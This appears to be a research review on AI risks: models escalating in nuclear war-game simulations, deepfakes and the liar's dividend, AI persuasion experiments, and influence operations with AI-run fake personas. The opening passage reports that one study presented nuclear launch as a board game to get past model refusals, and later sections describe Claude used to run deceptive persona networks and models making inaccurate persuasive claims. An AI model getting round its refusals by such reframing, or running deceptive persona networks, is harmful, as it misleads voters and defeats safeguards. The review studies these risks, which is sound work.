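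Changes that don't alter the strategic problem can matter just as much. When the two sides in Touchent's game were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs, but an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, so the simulation bypassed refusals that a real user might meet.

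Games may also reward the escalation they are meant to detect. In Payne's tournament, the side that chose the higher rung usually won territory, and a threat against cities counted fully only once someone had used a nuclear weapon. The rules tracked territory and military strength but not civilian deaths. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy was close to defeat on the fifth turn, threatened the other's cities on the seventh and won that turn. A model that escalates under such rules may just be playing well. But the rules didn't force escalation, since GPT-5.2 held back in most games without a deadline and lost to the other models.

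A model also has nothing to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that a model may not inherit this part of the taboo on nuclear use. People in war games don't face real destruction either, but they bring professional habits and experience of being responsible for others. Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games played only by models produce data about models, not about people in crises.

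Panda and Reddie think training texts may explain why models escalate. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials usually keep their doubts private. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark's low rates of nuclear use suggest that training on such texts doesn't lead models to escalate in every setting.

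The claim that AI is more willing than people to start a nuclear war needs a human comparison, and neither Payne's study nor the benchmark has one. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but their game had no nuclear options. People's choices also depend on the format. *Evidence of the unthinkable* tested the effect of tailored nuclear weapons in both a survey and a war game. Their presence made escalation more likely in the survey, but this effect was weaker in the game. A comparison would therefore need human experts to face the same scenarios and rules as the models.

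### Advice without authority

AI Frontiers argues that the scenario is unrealistic because political leaders keep control of their most important decisions. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also argues that a leader would be unlikely to follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. This is a strong argument against treating the simulations as forecasts of AI launching a war.

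It is less persuasive about the staff who prepare a leader's options. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne agrees that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but says AI systems are already advising human strategists. A leader might not know staff had used a model to draft the options, and automation bias could lead the staff to accept the model's suggestions too readily.

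A model that gives different answers to the same prompt could also mislead officers. Suppose it recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but if five officers ask separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. That officer may mistake a chance result for the model's usual answer.

Models can also influence policy long before a crisis. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank, used GPT-5.1 to simulate the effects of different nuclear postures. It ran each scenario 100 times, varying assumptions about alliance cohesion, leaders' appetite for risk and other factors. Repetition averages out random variation between runs, but it can't remove an error common to all of them. If GPT-5.1 overestimated how often threats make an opponent back down, all 100 runs could favour a more threatening posture.

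### What a more telling experiment would need

Jensen and colleagues call for experts to answer their scenarios and for tests of whether a model's advice changes people's decisions. Such a test could randomly assign teams of experienced officials to work with a model's advice, with advice from human staff, or with neither. The comparison with human staff matters because any adviser might make a team more aggressive.

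The teams should use the system as armed forces have configured it, since its instructions, documents and tools could change its answers. The teams should also be able to negotiate privately, consult allies or ask for more information. Researchers would need to vary deadlines independently of the plot, report accidents separately from deliberate choices, and test rules under which a nuclear strike wins no territory.

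Such an experiment would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, for example, a rise in the share of teams making a nuclear threat from 10% without a model's advice to 20% with it. Few institutions could recruit that many experienced officials, so a first study might test individual officers on short scenarios and use the full game only for the cases where the model's advice changed most decisions.

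## Fabricated media and doubt about real evidence

Voters, jurors and newspaper readers rarely see the events they have to judge, and for more than a century they have relied on photographs and recordings. AI can now produce pictures, voices and video of events that never happened. As a result, people could believe something false, doubt something true, or stop caring about the difference. These are quite different dangers, though people often describe them together as a general loss of truth.

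People believe fabricated recordings because they trust a recording as they would an eyewitness. Fakes can also affect people who doubt them. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 participants, an AI-made video of a politician and a crudely edited one both left people with a misperception, even though they found the videos hard to believe. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of real people, influenced even participants who believed a warning that the video was fake, though the framing of the task may have contributed.

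Someone who learns that convincing fakes exist may trust every recording less, including genuine ones, even without ever seeing a fake. A campaign to warn people about deepfakes could therefore reduce false beliefs while increasing doubt about real evidence.

People stop caring whether a claim is true when checking it takes more effort than the answer seems worth, or when loyalty matters more to them than accuracy. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the Indian outlet Jaipur Dialogues told its 459,000 followers on X to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false", and to bury news that harmed India even if it was true (Global Voices, *Guns, gags and trolls*, 2025). Fact-checks do little for people who follow such advice.

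There is little evidence on whether fabricated media makes people indifferent to the truth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated AI-generated fake news as about 20% less accurate than fake news written by humans, but shared both at a rate of roughly 12%. People may share a story they doubt as a joke or a warning, so this doesn't prove that they had stopped caring about the truth.

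### How well people recognise fakes

A useful test of whether people can spot fakes also has to measure how often they mistake real items for fakes, because someone who called every picture fake would catch all the fakes. People still do fairly well on portraits. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a web experiment, run from August 2025, with faces made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), a later analysis of the data, reports that the 1,667 participants were right about 85% of the time. They spotted 89% of the Imagen faces and 80% of the ChatGPT ones.

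When the images are difficult, people are only slightly better than chance at telling real ones from AI-generated ones. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult cases, and his 165 users were right 54% of the time. Ability also varies widely. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), 34% of the participants who saw at least ten images got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing.

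How well people detect fake video depends heavily on how it was made. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) had 87 people judge clips as real or AI-made. They recognised 79% of clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from text. They also called 36% of real clips fake, so they barely distinguished the text-generated clips from real ones. *FakeParts* (2025) found 75% accuracy among 80 people judging a mix of real and manipulated clips. The most relevant test for crises is *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), in which 20 reviewers could also answer "uncertain".

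| Material | People judging | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 1,667 | 85% | 14% |
| Crisis video | 20 | 60% | 23% |
| Video generated from text | 87 | 43% | 36% |

There are fewer good studies of voices. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country study from 2024 in which people often did no better than chance at recognising AI-generated images, audio and text. In 2023, Kimberly Mai and colleagues found that 529 listeners spotted 73% of fake speech clips. In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported that people recognised cloned voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The three studies used different voices and tasks, so they don't establish a trend. A cloned voice would probably be harder to detect on a poor phone line than in a laboratory.

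Participants in these tests know that many of the items are fake. Most recordings people encounter in daily life are real, so suspicion leads them to reject many real ones. If someone watched 1,000 crisis clips, 20 of them fake, and judged them as the reviewers did, they would catch about 12 fakes and wrongly reject about 223 real clips. Most of the clips they judged fake would be real, just as most missile alarms in peacetime are false.

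Groups can detect fabricated media better than individuals. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious items together. If 11 people were each right 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 75% of the time. But a good fake tends to fool many people in the same way, and members who copy the first confident answer add no independent judgement.

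Software can now beat young adults at spotting fake portraits, but its confidence is a less reliable guide than theirs to whether an answer is right. It is also worse at detecting fakes built from real material. In the crisis-video study, AI models trained to detect generated video caught 70.5% of clips made from text alone, but only 28.3% of clips generated from a supplied first and last frame.

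### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2018), in *Deep Fakes*, introduced the best-known term for doubt about real evidence, the "liar's dividend". It is the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake, because people know that fakes exist. They pointed out that a guilty person might also fabricate a recording that seemed to clear them, but an expert could expose it. Denying real evidence needs no technical skill, and it is more likely to work as the public becomes more aware of deepfakes.

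*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability. A viewer who believes that 1 in 50 damaging recordings is fabricated would give a denial a 2% chance of being true, before considering any other evidence. If the viewer later believes that 1 in 5 is fabricated, the chance for the same recording rises to 20%, even if the number of actual fakes has not changed.

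One remedy is for cameras to attach a digital signature that a forger can't copy. This would protect signed recordings but make unsigned ones less credible. If 90 of 100 damaging recordings are real, a denial has a 10% chance of being true. If 80 of the real ones are signed, half of the 20 unsigned recordings are fake, so a denial of an unsigned recording has a 50% chance of being true. Politicians would find it harder to lie about what they did at official events, but a witness who filmed a massacre on an old phone, or removed the signature to stay anonymous, might be less likely to be believed.

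Claiming that a recording is fabricated can help a defendant even if the judges are not persuaded, because the prosecution may have to spend time and money proving that it is authentic. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on trials at the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who claims that the voice giving an unlawful order on a video is a clone.

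Doubt can also contribute to a political crisis. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, suffered a stroke in October 2018, and his government later released a video of his New Year's address. Opponents suggested that it was a deepfake. A week after the address, soldiers attempted a coup, and their leader said it had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. Later examinations found no proof of fakery. The video failed to reassure people, but the soldiers may have acted because of Bongo's illness and long absence, whether or not it had been released.

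### Experiments with false denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the studies, some participants watched the video instead of reading about it. In most of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either no response from the politician or a made-up claim that the story was false. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and in the other, the politician blamed opponents.

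Across the studies, false denials of written stories raised an index of support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the denials stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when they blamed opponents. In the first study, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people who favoured the other party became more supportive.

Claims that a video was a deepfake mostly failed. The researchers tested both kinds of denial in February 2021 and November 2022. The only clear gain among the four results came in 2022, when the denial that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Between the two studies, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and Chesney and Citron's argument would predict that denials work better as awareness grows. But the later study also took place just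 after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger.

AI may have contributed little to the success of these denials. In one of the five studies, a claim of misinformation worked better than an apology, but its advantage over a plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Politicians could deny written accusations long before computers could generate fake faces. Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain, and that the false claims did not lower trust in the media compared with silence.

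At least some of the rise in support after a denial came from real doubt about the scandal. When the last study asked whether the politician "really said" the words, 44% of people who saw no denial believed it, compared with about 35% of those who saw one. In the early studies, support rose although belief in the scandal did not clearly fall, which could mean that some people were content with an excuse and indifferent to the truth. But those studies asked about "the story", which could have meant either the scandal or the politician's denial.

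A newer experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a liar's dividend for video. The researchers showed a German sample of 182 people, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Politicians who falsely claimed the video was a deepfake scored about 4.2 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability, while those who apologised scored about 3.0.

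This comparison may overstate the dividend, because a politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, and there was no group in which the politician stayed silent. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the advantage came through participants' suspicion that the video was fake. But people who read the apology for one of the two clips still rated it near "undecided" when asked whether someone had manipulated it, even though the video was real and the politician had just admitted that it was.

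### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Even a perfect fake has no effect unless people see it. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. Before generative AI, false stories were already cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user saw few of them. The people who consume most of them are a small, very active group, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions. Another million false stories would compete for the same limited attention.

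Better-quality misinformation should also make little difference if most people never see it. If 2% of the news people consume is false, doubling its appeal would raise the share to only about 4%. Simon and his co-authors calculate that misinformation would have to gain 20 to 100 times as much appeal as reliable news to shift the balance between the two. They also doubt that the liar's dividend depends on AI, and point out that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, on which he boasted about groping women, without needing deepfakes. They think party loyalty and trust in the person making the denial matter more than the technology.

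The 2024 elections tested these predictions. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that the large effects many people had forecast did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Simon and Altay were checking their own earlier argument, but other work supports their conclusion. The Alan Turing Institute monitored Britain's general election in July 2024 and identified only 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes.

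The elections count strongly against the prediction that fakes would overwhelm voters, but they can't rule out small effects. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a fake that moved half a point could decide a close race unnoticed. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* attributed the lack of evidence about the effects of such campaigns to gaps in research, not to proof that they fail. AI video has improved since 2024, but this weakens the sceptics' case less than it might seem to, because their argument is about how much people want to watch and believe.

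Averages are a poor guide to rare events such as coups and riots, which need only a small group of people. *Misinformation reloaded?* also acknowledges that its evidence comes mainly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Demand for news can change quickly too. In a war, people who normally ignore the news may check it every few minutes, before reliable reporters have anything to tell them.

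### What awareness does to a newspaper's readers

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) used the leading German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to test whether people who learn about fakes come to distrust all news sources, including reliable ones. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took a short quiz. A randomly chosen half tried to work out which pictures AI had made, while the others had to name the countries where photographs were taken.

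Participants got 28% of the answers in the AI quiz right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among its four options. Compared with the other group, their concern about misinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations, and their trust in news outlets and social media platforms fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell too, but they visited it more often. Among about 6,000 people whose behaviour the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz made 2.5% more visits over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions after five months.

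Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers want accurate information and a good newspaper can partly protect itself against fakes. Suppose a reader expects the newspaper to be right 95% of the time and a social media feed 80% of the time. After the quiz, the reader might lower these figures to 93% and 65%. The reader now trusts both less, but the newspaper's lead has grown from 15 points to 28, so the newspaper is more valuable to the reader.

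The experiment is good evidence that lower trust need not drive people away from reliable sources, but weaker evidence about people who have no such source. Participants in the comparison group already rated the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* 2.9 out of 3 for trust, and the increase in visits came from heavy readers, with almost no change among light ones. The rise in concern may also be short-lived. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no lasting difference, although the sample was not the same.

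### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and began missile strikes on 7 May, and the two nuclear-armed states fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. The Indian fact-checker Uzair Rizvi said in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that "a month's worth" of misinformation hit social media within a few hours.

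The best-known fake showed Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's spokesman, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. According to The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK*, its makers had spliced real footage of a news conference with fabricated content. NewsMeter's *Fact Check* reported that five of seven audio detectors classified the voice as synthetic with high confidence. Users had shared the video on X nearly 700,000 times by 9 May, according to Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025). The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* reported that it also reached Indian prime-time television, as did a deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, conceding defeat. Fact-checkers were quicker to debunk a video of Trump threatening to "destroy Pakistan", and Bellingcat judged its impact minimal.

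Many of the falsehoods needed no AI. The Indian channel Aaj Tak showed missiles that it said were hitting the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur, but Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) traced the footage to Israeli strikes on Gaza in October 2023. RNZ (2025) describes how several outlets passed off a 2023 naval exercise as an Indian attack on the port of Karachi, while other posts used scenes from video games. Accounts on the Pakistani side invented drone strikes and an attack on civilians at the Ambala air base. These cases support the sceptics' point that old footage with a new caption can be enough to mislead people, but they count against the sceptics' view that most people rarely meet misinformation, because national broadcasters were spreading it.

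It is much harder to establish who believed the fakes. Broadcasters who aired the Chaudhry video evidently thought it was real or didn't check, but shares and views don't show what the audience thought. An expert quoted by RNZ believed the video had undermined Pakistani morale, as intended. But the accounts that spread it were largely Indian, which suggests it mainly pleased people who already wanted it to be true.

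False evidence also made true reports easier to dismiss. When Pakistan claimed to have shot down Indian aircraft, people shared old photographs of crashed jets as proof. India's embassy in Beijing accused the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* of spreading disinformation when it reported one such claim. Dawn's *Fact check* notes that on 31 May General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, admitted that India had lost jets but did not say how many. Later that year Pakistani users shared a deepfake that resembled this real admission, in which India's army chief admitted that six jets had been lost and 250 soldiers had died.

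*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), by CSOH, a research group that studies organised hate, claims that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation". The sequence of events gives this little support. India's first strikes came before the Chaudhry video, which appeared on 8 May. Pakistan's air force could count its own aircraft, and both armed forces had radar and pilots' reports. No public evidence links either side's military orders to false online content.

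Fabricated media could more plausibly lead to escalation through public opinion. *Deep Fakes* warned in 2018 that a well-timed fake could limit a government's options by inflaming its public. Indian viewers who thought their navy had destroyed Karachi's port might well have opposed a ceasefire, but the two governments agreed to one within four days. Public anger may have made them strike harder before then, but neither government has published the records of ministers' and commanders' discussions needed to show this.

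The Chaudhry video was about losses that Pakistan could check within minutes. A fake that the other side couldn't check in time, such as a recording of a general ordering crews to prepare nuclear missiles, would be more dangerous. Intelligence officers might doubt the recording, but it could still make them more likely to believe a false missile alarm.

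## Persuasion and networks of fake accounts

AI can change people's opinions by arguing with them directly or by making a view look more popular than it is. Some researchers fear this could damage political cohesion, the willingness of citizens to live under the same rules as people they disagree with.

For that to happen, AI must be able to change people's minds, and the change must last long enough to affect how they vote or treat each other. AI must also reach and persuade large numbers of people who never signed up for a study, and campaigns on opposite sides must not cancel each other out. There is strong evidence that AI can change minds, but much weaker evidence for the other conditions.

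### How far a conversation changes minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings after the chat with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved the average by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. These figures measure the change in average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

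Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added only about 0.4 points. Training for persuasion could have a larger effect. The researchers had a small, freely available model write at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive system without relying on a large AI company.

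*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

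| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, where words can't be delivered that quickly.

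### Whether the claims are true

Fact-checks of 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments rated 81% as accurate, but the instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to supply information, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

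Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models may simply make more mistakes when they produce many factual claims.

In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that the other side had lied. An honest campaign therefore has no obvious disadvantage in a single conversation, but it can't rely on its audience to punish a dishonest rival.

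### How long the effect lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. The 2026 team surveyed 2,782 participants again in September, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

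In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus, which they could keep or give to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, three times as much as talking to professional fundraisers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

A campaign using such a system would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote, or keep talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. If repeated conversations did either, the ten-month figure would be of little use for predicting the effect of a chatbot that someone uses every day.

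### From paid volunteers to an electorate

Few voters will spend a quarter of an hour debating policy with a stranger's chatbot, but the researchers paid participants in these experiments to read political arguments. Payment doesn't fully explain their attention, because participants in the 2025 study could leave with their fee after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average. Still, they had already set the time aside, and nothing else was competing for it.

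Opinions about well-known politicians may also be harder to change than opinions about policies. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck analysed 59 randomised experiments on American political advertising and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience.

Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. If 5% of voters each had one conversation as effective as those in the 2026 experiments, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points that day, and about 0.1 points would remain ten months later. This could decide a very close vote, but it is far from mass manipulation.

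There was little sign that AI-made advertising had a large effect on the American midterm elections in November 2026. Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on such advertisements, more than 90% of it to support Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). In 2024, they spent about $50,000. The Democrats still won a landslide, as many polls had predicted. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* quotes experts who attribute the result partly to discontent with the Republicans. However, these were advertisements, not conversations, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

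Limited attention is much less of an obstacle for the companies whose chatbots people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to these systems every week, sometimes about politics. A company could reach many of them by changing how its model discusses an issue, and so could a government able to give the company orders. Whoever controls a popular chatbot is therefore better placed to reach people at scale than an outside campaign that has to start conversations with strangers.

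### How AI swarms would differ from older bots

Fake accounts can influence people by changing what they think others believe, even without winning an argument. Operators of older networks had many accounts post or share the same message on a schedule, so that a platform's software would treat it as popular. This made the networks easier to detect, since independent people rarely post the same words at the same time. Running more convincing accounts took human labour, and even then the results could be poor. In the Russian operation on Twitter during the 2016 American election, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

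*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a possible successor, the "malicious AI swarm". This is a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories, which pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The accounts adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One account might spend months discussing fishing in a local group before making a point about an election, while another makes the same point to students in different words.

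Networks of fake accounts are dangerous because they make it look as if many people independently agree. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and neighbours are right about such things 60% of the time. If five neighbours independently endorse the claim, the reader can be about 88% sure that it is true. But if one operator controls all five accounts and would post the claim whether or not it was true, their agreement is not evidence, and the reader should still think the claim is 50% likely to be true.

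People who know about swarms would also have reason to discount what strangers tell them, which would directly affect social trust. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that one operator runs the five accounts, the accounts' agreement justifies only about 52% confidence, even when all five belong to real neighbours. Like the liar's dividend, this harm can occur without any fakes.

### What operators have done so far

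Some operations already have a few of these features. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a political influence service had used its Claude model to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Claude also decided when the accounts should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral. Candid.Technology reported that the operators tracked each persona's traits and past activity, and set the accounts to respond with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots.

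Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes larger but often cruder efforts. One operation, which the company traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites and used more than 250 fake accounts to promote them. In September 2025 its sites posted almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, a pattern a true swarm would avoid. Another operation ran about 1,000 fake accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia, and made each one look like a real user for a while before using it.

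Most of the content that Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine interest. It reached its largest real audiences through state media, including radio and television. This supports the view that producing content is easier than finding an audience for it, but Anthropic shut down several operations before they could build one. Anthropic also can't see campaigns that run on other companies' models.

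Influence operations can reach more people through accounts that already have large followings. In October 2026, the Russian operation Storm-1516 posted two fake videos about a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. Fifteen suspected bots shared them immediately, and three accounts with large followings posted one of them about 12 hours later. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reported that this video had about 857,000 views within a day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* adds that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about the Texas candidate James Talarico, who later won.

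Fake accounts can produce a noticeable share of the posts in a political discussion. The monitoring company Cyabra studied six midterm races and judged that about one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. Among replies to the candidates for governor of Georgia, the share was one in four (UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026)). But people ran some of these accounts themselves, the share of posts doesn't show how many people saw them, and Cyabra had no evidence that the activity changed any votes.

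None of these cases shows a swarm with all the features described in the *Science* article. Thousands of personas that run millions of small experiments and adjust to the results without supervision are still a projection. Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms to depend on how platforms rank posts and whether those platforms profit from fake engagement.

### Using AI to reduce division

The same ability to marshal facts can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a version of GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories in conversations with Americans who believed them. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Costello and colleagues have since shown that models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the technique's effect depends largely on who writes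 the model's instructions.

Models can also be used to mediate disagreements rather than to persuade. In another 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues asked small groups in Britain for their opinions on divisive questions. A model drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. However, the participants had agreed to look for common ground, which committed partisans might refuse to do.

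Helpful uses of AI may not offset harmful ones. Schroeder and colleagues argue that outrage spreads further than civil discussion, and that honest groups can't use impersonation and deceit. Their argument is plausible, but they don't test it. Ordinary rival campaigns could cancel each other out more easily. If one side reached 6% of voters and the other 4%, each with a 13-point effect, the net shift would be about a quarter of a point. Much would depend on whether both sides had equally good models and whether the companies supplying those models let them argue for either position.

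### What harm to cohesion would look like

Even if rival campaigns left average opinion unchanged, they could push people's views further apart. Suppose half of a country rates a policy at 40 on average and the other half at 60. If each campaign talks only to its own supporters and moves them five points further from the other side, the national average stays at 50 but the gap grows from 20 points to 30. Campaigns that reached the other side's supporters might instead narrow the gap, since in the 2026 experiments 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI.

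Harm to cohesion would show up as lower trust in strangers, less willingness to accept an election defeat, or people leaving public debate out of fear, not just as a wider gap in opinion. An operation can frighten people out of public debate without persuading anyone. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, sees "no chance" that the China-linked network Spamouflage will sway a real political conversation in the United States. But he told the Associated Press, in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), that it has been more effective at suppressing information, and that its accounts often harass members of the Chinese diaspora.

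Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted by CNA, argues that the larger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. He is right about election results, but showing that AI causes such a loss would take separate evidence. National surveys alone can't provide it, because Americans' trust in each other had been falling for decades before chatbots existed.

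A better test would put volunteers on a realistic social network for several months. Researchers could randomly decide which groups contained AI accounts and which were warned about such accounts, then measure trust, willingness to accept defeat and contact with opponents. They could estimate the damage done by the accounts from groups that had them but weren't warned, and the damage done by suspicion from groups that were warned but had none. The volunteers would have to consent to this deception in advance, which might make even the unwarned groups more suspicious than ordinary users.

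## AI in communication between people

People can also come to doubt messages from real friends and colleagues, because AI may have helped to write them. In AI-mediated communication between people, AI writes, edits, suggests or interprets messages for one of them. Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) includes everything from autocorrect to systems that hold a whole conversation with little supervision, as well as tools for the recipient, such as software that claims to detect lies. It excludes assistants such as Siri, which don't represent another person, and the algorithms that decide which posts people see.

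### Why AI help could weaken trust

A letter of apology means something to a friend partly because it takes effort. Suppose half of the people who hurt a friend are sorry, and 80% of them write a thoughtful letter, compared with 20% of those who aren't sorry. A friend who receives such a letter can be 80% sure that the writer is sorry. If a chatbot makes the letter easy to write, perhaps 90% of those who are sorry and 80% of those who aren't will send one, and the friend can then be only about 53% sure. The wording of a job application can lose its value as a sign of competence in the same way.

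Readers usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote something, so they may suspect people who wrote every word themselves. More reassuringly, Hancock and colleagues also suggested that readers might still hold the sender responsible for the words, just as people still blame the writer, not the spellchecker, for spelling mistakes.

### What suspicion does

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) tested these ideas with profiles from the home-rental website Airbnb, in a different paper with the same main title, *AI-Mediated Communication*. Participants read hosts' descriptions of themselves and rated how trustworthy each host seemed, from 0 to 100. People had written all the profiles, but the researchers told some participants otherwise.

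In the first experiment, with 389 participants, one group believed that the hosts had written all ten profiles and the other believed that AI had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6. In the second experiment, participants heard that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host, though some may have suspected AI because they already disliked the host.

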